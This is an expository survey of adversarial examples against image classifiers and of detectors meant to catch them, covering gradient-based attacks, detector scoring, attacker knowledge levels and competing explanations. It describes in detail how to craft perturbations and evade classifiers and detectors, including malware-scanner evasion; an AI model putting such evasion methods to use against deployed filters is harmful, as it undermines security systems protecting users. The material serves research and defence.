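# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and the detectors trained to catch them

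## Image classifiers, adversarial attacks and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-studied examples are images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Early attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to recognise and reject the altered images instead, which seemed easier. They proposed detectors, which are procedures that label an input clean or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, counted ten such proposals in seven papers from roughly a single year. Many detectors are small neural networks trained on both clean and adversarial examples.

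A detector's measured performance depends heavily on the attack that produced its test images and on how its designers count errors.

### A classifier as a stack of layers

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights $A^i$, adds a vector $b^i$, and applies a simple non-linear function:

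$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i F^{i-1}(x) + b^i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the resulting values are the layer's activations. Most image networks use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture, so each activation depends on a patch of it.

The last layer gives one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

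$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Users read these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest one.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, $J(x,y) = -\log p(y|x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. It is near 0 when the network is confident and correct, and about 4.6 when the true class gets a probability of 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

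An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value increased. Many attacks start from this gradient because backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes it with almost no extra computation.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to the nearest whole number. The network's output was 0.11 at the point (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although both points round to (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input spikes sharply between these points, so an attacker who can compute the derivative can find where a small change to that input will greatly change the output.

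### Three datasets

Nearly all experiments on detectors use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and ordinary networks label more than 99% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. It is considerably harder, and the best networks of 2017 labelled about 95% correctly. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so an attacker can change 268,203 numbers per image, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

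### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the original, $\delta = x' - x$, and its size is the distortion. Three measures are in common use, all of them $L_p$ norms:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

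The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ measures can rank the same two perturbations differently. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01. The $L_\infty$ distortion is 0.01 and the $L_2$ distortion is about 0.55, but the $L_0$ distortion is 1,024 because every pixel has changed. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white gives a distortion of 1 on all three measures. The one-pixel change is therefore much smaller by $L_0$ but larger by $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly, and they use all three because earlier work did.

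Papers also use different scales for pixel values, some from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16 in one paper is about 0.06 in another.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder and usually need more distortion. The distinction matters on ImageNet because an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

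### The attacks

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with a slow numerical search. Later attacks were faster or more exact, and researchers have trained and tested detectors mostly on images made with six of them. The fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent try to maximize the classifier's error within a fixed distortion limit. DeepFool, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead search for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification.

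**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The method moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They defend this large $\epsilon$ by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The method does less well on ImageNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives an error rate of 63–69% for $\epsilon$ between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Raising $\epsilon$ sixteenfold barely raises the error rate because the method uses the slope of the loss only at the original image.

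**Basic iterative method (BIM).** The remedy of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, was to take many small steps and measure the slope again after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\}$$

Clipping moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit and keeps it a legal pixel value. Each step was 1 on the 255 scale, and an attack with $\epsilon = 16$ took 20 steps. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest limits. Raising $\epsilon$ barely made the attack more effective until it passed 32, when the changes were beginning to ruin the image. The iterative version fooled the network more often with finer changes. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein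 and colleagues (2017), who trained one of the best-known detectors, added an $L_2$ version that steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** The update is nearly the same:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves a point that has left the set back to the nearest point in it. Unlike BIM, the attack starts at a random point within the limit, and the attacker can restart it many times and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers.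 From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do significantly better. The experiments support this conjecture well, though Mądry and colleagues concede that there may be isolated points with higher loss that gradient-based attacks don't find.

**DeepFool.** If a two-class classifier were linear, with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its boundary would be flat and the shortest way across would be the perpendicular:

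$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Because real decision boundaries are curved, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The perturbations were around five times smaller than those of FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image, against 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool is untargeted, and because it stops just over the boundary, the attacker can't control how confident the classifier is in the wrong label.

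**The saliency-map attack (JSMA).** Papernot and colleagues went after $L_0$. For a target class $t$ they give each pixel $i$ the score

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

and set the score to zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's probability or raise the combined probability of the other classes. A high score marks a pixel that helps the target and hurts its rivals. The attack changes the best pixels, in practice two at a time, recomputes the scores, and goes on until the label flips or the budget runs out. The result is a scattering of pixels changed by a lot, where FGSM leaves a faint pattern over the whole image. Searching over pairs is affordable on a digit but takes about $2^{36}$ operations per step on an ImageNet picture.

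**The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W).** Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack treats the two aims, a small change and a wrong label, as a single quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\big)$$

The second term shrinks as the target class overtakes the closest competing class. The attacker finds the constant $c$ by trial. If $c$ is too small, the search fails to change the original label, and if it is too large, the search produces a wrong label but distorts the image more than necessary. A change of variables, $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, keeps pixel values valid throughout the search.

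Much of the attack's strength comes from using logits, which change at a much steadier rate than probabilities. If the correct class leads the target by 10 logits, the target's probability is about 0.00005. Closing a fifth of that gap raises the probability only to about 0.0003, so a search guided by probabilities has almost no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of one probability-based loss averaged about a millionth near the clean image and one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search.

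The parameter $\kappa$ sets the confidence by requiring the target class to lead by at least $\kappa$ logits. At $\kappa = 0$, the target only has to be just ahead. High-confidence examples require more distortion but transfer more often, meaning that they also fool models other than the one they were made for. The attack also has $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions. The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly, freezing the least useful pixel each time, until changing the remaining pixels can no longer produce an adversarial example.

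Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks and several earlier ones on the same networks, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. Each cell below gives the mean distortion of successful attempts and the success rate.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | $L_\infty$ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
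| C&W | $L_\infty$ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| JSMA, using logits | $L_0$ | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | none (0%) |
| C&W | $L_0$ | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
| C&W | $L_2$ | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |

The experiment tried every $\epsilon$ for FGSM and counted a failure only when none worked, so too tight a limit does not explain FGSM's failures. DeepFool has no row because it cannot target a chosen class. In the untargeted comparison on ImageNet, it always succeeded, with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.91 compared with 0.32 for C&W.

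FGSM and JSMA are thus weak attacks. BIM, PGD and C&W are strong, and DeepFool sits in between because it is reliable but needs more distortion than C&W. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes its own detector, likewise ranks C&W above all earlier methods for success at minimal distortion. FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast enough to run inside a training loop and to provide evidence for their theory of why adversarial examples exist, not to be a strong attack. It is also the easiest attack to run, so it appears constantly in the early detection papers. A high detection rate against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a detector works, because a real attacker has no reason to use FGSM.

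### What the attacker knows

All six attacks need gradients, so in their basic form they need access to the classifier's weights. Security researchers call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge in its official terminology for attacks on machine learning. Attackers without access to the weights can still train a substitute model, attack it, and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original classifier.

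Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper distinguishes three levels. An unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge" in the papers) attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owners trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, and so would naturally build a copy and attack that. An attacker with full access ("perfect-knowledge") also has the detector's parameters, and can add the detector's output to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. An adaptive attacker is anyone who designs the attack with the detector in mind.

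It makes sense to test a detector against the unaware attacker first, because a detector that misses that attacker's images will also fail the harder tests. The test against an attacker with full access comes next. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the one with full access.

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that an attacker has full access. Metzen and colleagues point out that a system usually has to show users its classifications but can hide the detector's outputs, so access to the detector's gradients is a strong assumption. Carlini and Wagner, writing about classifiers in 2016, called the assumption of complete access both conservative and realistic, because an attacker without it can use a substitute model. Their argument extends to detectors only if attacks on a copied detector also work on the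 original, which experiments can test.

### Counting hits and false alarms

At a given setting, a detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Papers often call the true positive rate the detection rate. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compute it only over adversarial examples that fool the classifier. This is fairer because a failed attack does no harm even if the detector misses it.

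Most detectors give each input a score, and the user sets a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a perfect detector's curve passes through the corner where it catches every attack with no false alarms. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It is a convenient summary, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use in practice, such as those that reject half of all clean images.

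Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, like the set Metzen and colleagues built to train their detector, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms scores 60%. So does one that catches every attack but also flags 80% of the clean images. The first might be useful in a real system, but the second would make it unusable.

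The balanced test set is itself misleading, because adversarial inputs are presumably rare in ordinary use. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a balanced test 95% of its alarms would be correct. In use, out of 1,000 inputs, it flags the one adversarial input with probability 0.95, and it flags about 50 of the 999 clean ones. That makes about 51 alarms, of which under 2% are genuine. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, and $T$ and $F$ are the true and false positive rates, the genuine share of alarms is

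$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 95% of attacks raises the share of alarms that are genuine to about 9%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to just below 0.1%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Attackers choose how often to attack, so the share might be far higher for a system under sustained attack. False alarms also vary in how serious they are. Asking a user to retake a photograph is a minor inconvenience, but handing control of a car back to its driver is more serious. Still, the arithmetic is the reason Carlini and Wagner ask detector designers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

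A detection rate may be uninformative against an adaptive attacker with full access, because the attacker can keep increasing the perturbation until the image evades the detector. Carlini and Wagner therefore also report the mean $L_2$ distortion an attacker needs with and without the detector. A detector that attackers can always evade may still be useful if evasion requires changes that a person would notice.

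## The 2013 finding and the explanations offered for it

Attacks on machine-learning classifiers began almost a decade before the 2013 finding. The first studies were of spam filters, which spammers had a financial reason to probe for weaknesses.

### Evasion before deep networks

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. The filter, naive Bayes, weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. A spammer who knows the weights looks for the changes that bring the total below the filter's threshold with the least effort, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding them. On 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A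 second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed only 93 of the altered messages, but its designers had to know that strategy and how much effort it took. When the two sides took turns adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words typical of legitimate mail became signs of spam as soon as spammers used them, and became useful to spammers again after they stopped using them.

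Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know a filter's weights, so the attacker in their 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that this is enough to evade a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier. If they are yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, and every change counts equally, the attacker needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek then attacked two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs that got started, the total change was within 17% of the minimum, and in the worst run it was 50% above the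 minimum. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, the median number of queries was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended evasion attacks to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The classifiers give each input a score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious inputs. The attacker follows the gradient of $g$ to lower the score step by step, keeping the input within a maximum distance of the original. One demonstration caused a linear classifier to classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, though the changes to the digit were easy to see.

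The main test was on malware in PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects can corrupt a PDF. When the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. An attacker who had only a copy of the classifier, trained on 100 files, did almost as well.

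The search stopped early on neural networks because their scores are almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left it no slope to follow. This made the networks seem much safer at first. Biggio and colleagues overcame this by adding a second, "mimicry" term to the objective, which rewards the attacker for approaching regions where known harmless files are common. The term often leads the attacker to make more changes. It also matters for detection, because moving toward regions full of ordinary inputs makes the altered input look less unusual.

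### The two results of Szegedy and colleagues

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that invisible changes to an image could make some of the best image classifiers of the time misclassify it. Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware scanners had left the message or the malicious code intact, but nobody claimed that those changes were invisible.

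The first result in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is about activations and involves no attack. Researchers had been trying to learn what a hidden unit responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer, this means finding the images with the largest $\langle\phi(x), e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ picks out unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which ranks images by a random weighted sum of all the units' activations. They tried this on an MNIST network and on AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a single unit. For example, the top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left.

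"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that individual units have no special role. The evidence is a visual comparison of small groups of images, so it is suggestive at best. If the conclusion is right, a detector that uses activations should examine whole layers rather than look for a single telltale unit.

The second result is the adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

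$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values legal. The first is awkward because a label jumps from one class to another and so gives the search no gradient. They therefore replaced it with a loss that falls smoothly as the network comes to favour $l$:

$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

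They solved this for a given $c$ using a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. They then checked the label and tried different values of $c$ to find the smallest perturbation that worked, much as Carlini and Wagner later did. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

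"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the method found adversarial examples for every network and every image tested. For AlexNet, the paper shows a school bus and other randomly chosen pictures, altered so that the network labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If this is the measure the paper used for MNIST, the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, it is less than 2 steps on the usual 255-step scale.

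Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, making them hardly readable, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size (0.06) reduced accuracy to 0%. The networks are therefore fairly stable when images are changed in most directions, but very unstable in a few.

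### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues expected the exact perturbations to be accidents of a particular training run. To check, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks. They made adversarial examples from test images for a network trained on the first half, then tested the other two on them. The table gives the error rates. For comparison, both networks misclassified 2.1% of clean test images.

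| Change to the test images | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial perturbation (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations transferred only weakly to the network trained on different images, which misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.1% of the clean ones. A minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's boundary, so it fails on any network whose boundary is slightly farther away. Enlarging the perturbations raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Enlarged perturbations made for the network trained on the second half of the data caused a 27% error rate in the network with the same layer sizes trained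 on the first half. The two networks had no training images in common, so overfitting to particular images can't be the whole explanation, and any account of adversarial examples has to explain why separate networks share them.

### How far a network can stretch a small change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a network could amplify a small change. The Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of layer $k$ is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs:

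$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k\|r\|$$

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so $L_k$ is at most the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For AlexNet's eight layers, these bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, ignoring any effect of the normalisation layers.

The true amplification may be much smaller than the product, which is reached only if the change enters every layer in exactly the direction that layer stretches most. The layer before may never produce that direction. ReLU also sets many values to zero, which removes part of the change. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a small perturbation can change the label, although a small bound would guarantee that none can. The calculation also has no bearing on transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge.

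### Rare pockets

A network can label new images accurately even though a misclassified image lies right beside almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be so rare that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet spread so densely that one lies near every image, just as there are rational numbers near every real number.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) illustrated the analogy with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so random tests find no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. Such a classifier is possible, but nobody has explained why training would produce anything like it.

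The evidence is also against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a clean digit and moved along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches of the line, whereas fine pockets would have made the label change repeatedly. Pockets at precise locations would also be unlikely to coincide in separately trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples even for linear classifiers, at a distortion of only 0.062. A linear classifier separates two classes with one flat boundary, so it cannot have pockets.

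A related idea was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks would remove. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, and an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

Adversarial examples would be hard to detect if they lay in pockets. Any smooth measure of how typical an image is gives almost the same value to an image and its nearest neighbours, so it couldn't separate an adversarial example from the normal images around it. Training a detector on known adversarial examples wouldn't help much either, because learning where some pockets are wouldn't reveal the others. The long unbroken regions that Goodfellow and colleagues found are easier for a detector to learn.

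### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is the opposite of extreme non-linearity. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w\cdot x$, and add a perturbation $\eta$:

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation that most increases a linear score with weights $w$ is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the fast gradient sign step for that score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with $n$ even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

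For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, suppose that all the weights have size 0.05 and that each value may change by 8/255, or about 0.031. Changes aligned with the weights shift the score by

$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.09, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$. In a two-class model that turns the score into a probability, a score of 2.4 means 92% confidence. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to −2.4 and the confidence to 8%, whereas random noise of the same size leaves the confidence at about 91%. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast between adversarial changes and noise.

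Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. ReLU, for example, is made of two straight pieces. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear around the image, and its success is evidence that the approximation is good. By contrast, a classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near a learned centre, made its mistakes with low confidence. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

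Linearity also offers an explanation for transfer. Networks trained on the same task may all resemble a linear classifier trained on that task, and so be vulnerable to changes in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for a deep network on a simple linear classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial-basis classifier agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. That is still well above chance with ten digits to choose from, so similarity to a linear model accounts for a good part of the agreement but perhaps not all of it.

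Tanay and Griffin raised two objections. The first is that $w\cdot x$ also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect needn't grow relative to the score. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than 50, and trained a linear classifier on each size. Causing the classifier to mislabel 99% of the digits took a perturbation of $L_2$ length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage. This rules out image resolution as a cause, but it is weaker evidence about dimension in general, because most of the new pixels were interpolated from their neighbours and added little independent information.

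Their second objection is a counterexample: a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. It separates two artificial classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker can change its classification only by turning the right half grey and then towards the other colour, which would change a person's answer too.

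Linearity explains how many tiny changes can add up and why simple attacks work, but not why the weights of real classifiers are so sensitive to changes that people ignore. The linear explanation is moderately encouraging for detection, because the direction of the perturbation matters more than its exact location. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same perturbation can work on different clean images, so a detector could learn its pattern. But a detector built from the same nearly linear parts would have the same weakness, and an attacker could combine many small changes to shift its score too.

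### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to cut the sheet in the right place, but training hardly constrains the angle of the cut. If the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, every image is close to the boundary, and a short step off the sheet crosses it.

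They worked this out for linear classifiers. Their reference point is the classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearer average image, whose boundary lies midway between the two averages. For a boundary that passes close to that midpoint, they define the strength of its adversarial examples as the angle between its weight vector and that of the reference classifier. Now tilt the boundary along a direction in which the data have variance $v_z$, from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$. If the data are normally distributed, with variance $v_\perp$ in the direction that originally separated the classes, the share of images whose label changes is

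$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

With $v_\perp=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels, so the classifier is almost as accurate as before. But an image on the sheet that was 0.99 units from the boundary is now 0.16 units away, so an attacker needs less than a sixth of the distortion.

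Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilting that makes a classifier more accurate from tilting that only fits accidents of the training set. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, should prevent the second kind, and in their experiments with support vector machines its strength controlled the angle. This fits the earlier figures of Szegedy and colleagues, in which very strong regularisation of a linear MNIST classifier raised the distortion needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) places tilting closer to the original account of Szegedy and colleagues than to the linear one. Unlike the pockets explanation, though, tilting needs no strange boundary, so it applies to linear models. It is weakest in the step from linear classifiers to deep networks, which Tanay and Griffin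 illustrate but do not derive.

Tilting is the most hopeful explanation for anyone building a detector. In the example above, the shortest path across the tilted boundary moves the image about 0.15 units in a direction where real images have a standard deviation of 0.001. A detector that measured variation in that direction could hardly miss a shift of about 150 standard deviations. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep the image on the sheet, but would then have to change it much more.

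Training a network on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool, but may also make the examples that still fool it harder to detect. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture that such training removes the tilt, so that the remaining adversarial examples stay close to the sheet of real images. They found that training against stronger attacks did bring adversarial examples closer to that sheet.

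### Predictive features that people do not use

Harmful tilting is a training error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are often right to use the patterns that make them vulnerable, because those patterns predict the label.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

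$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label, at some level $\gamma>0$, after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for relying on such features.

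A made-up case with two measurements shows why an accurate classifier would rely on one that a small change can reverse. Suppose that the first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first alone gives the right class 84% of the time and the second 98%, because the second varies so little within each class. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean in the positive class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class scores $1+4=5$. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.2 brings the score to $1-4=-3$. The attack works even though nothing went wrong in training, and ignoring the second measurement would reduce the classifier's accuracy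 to 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class, added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. When they picked the targets at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

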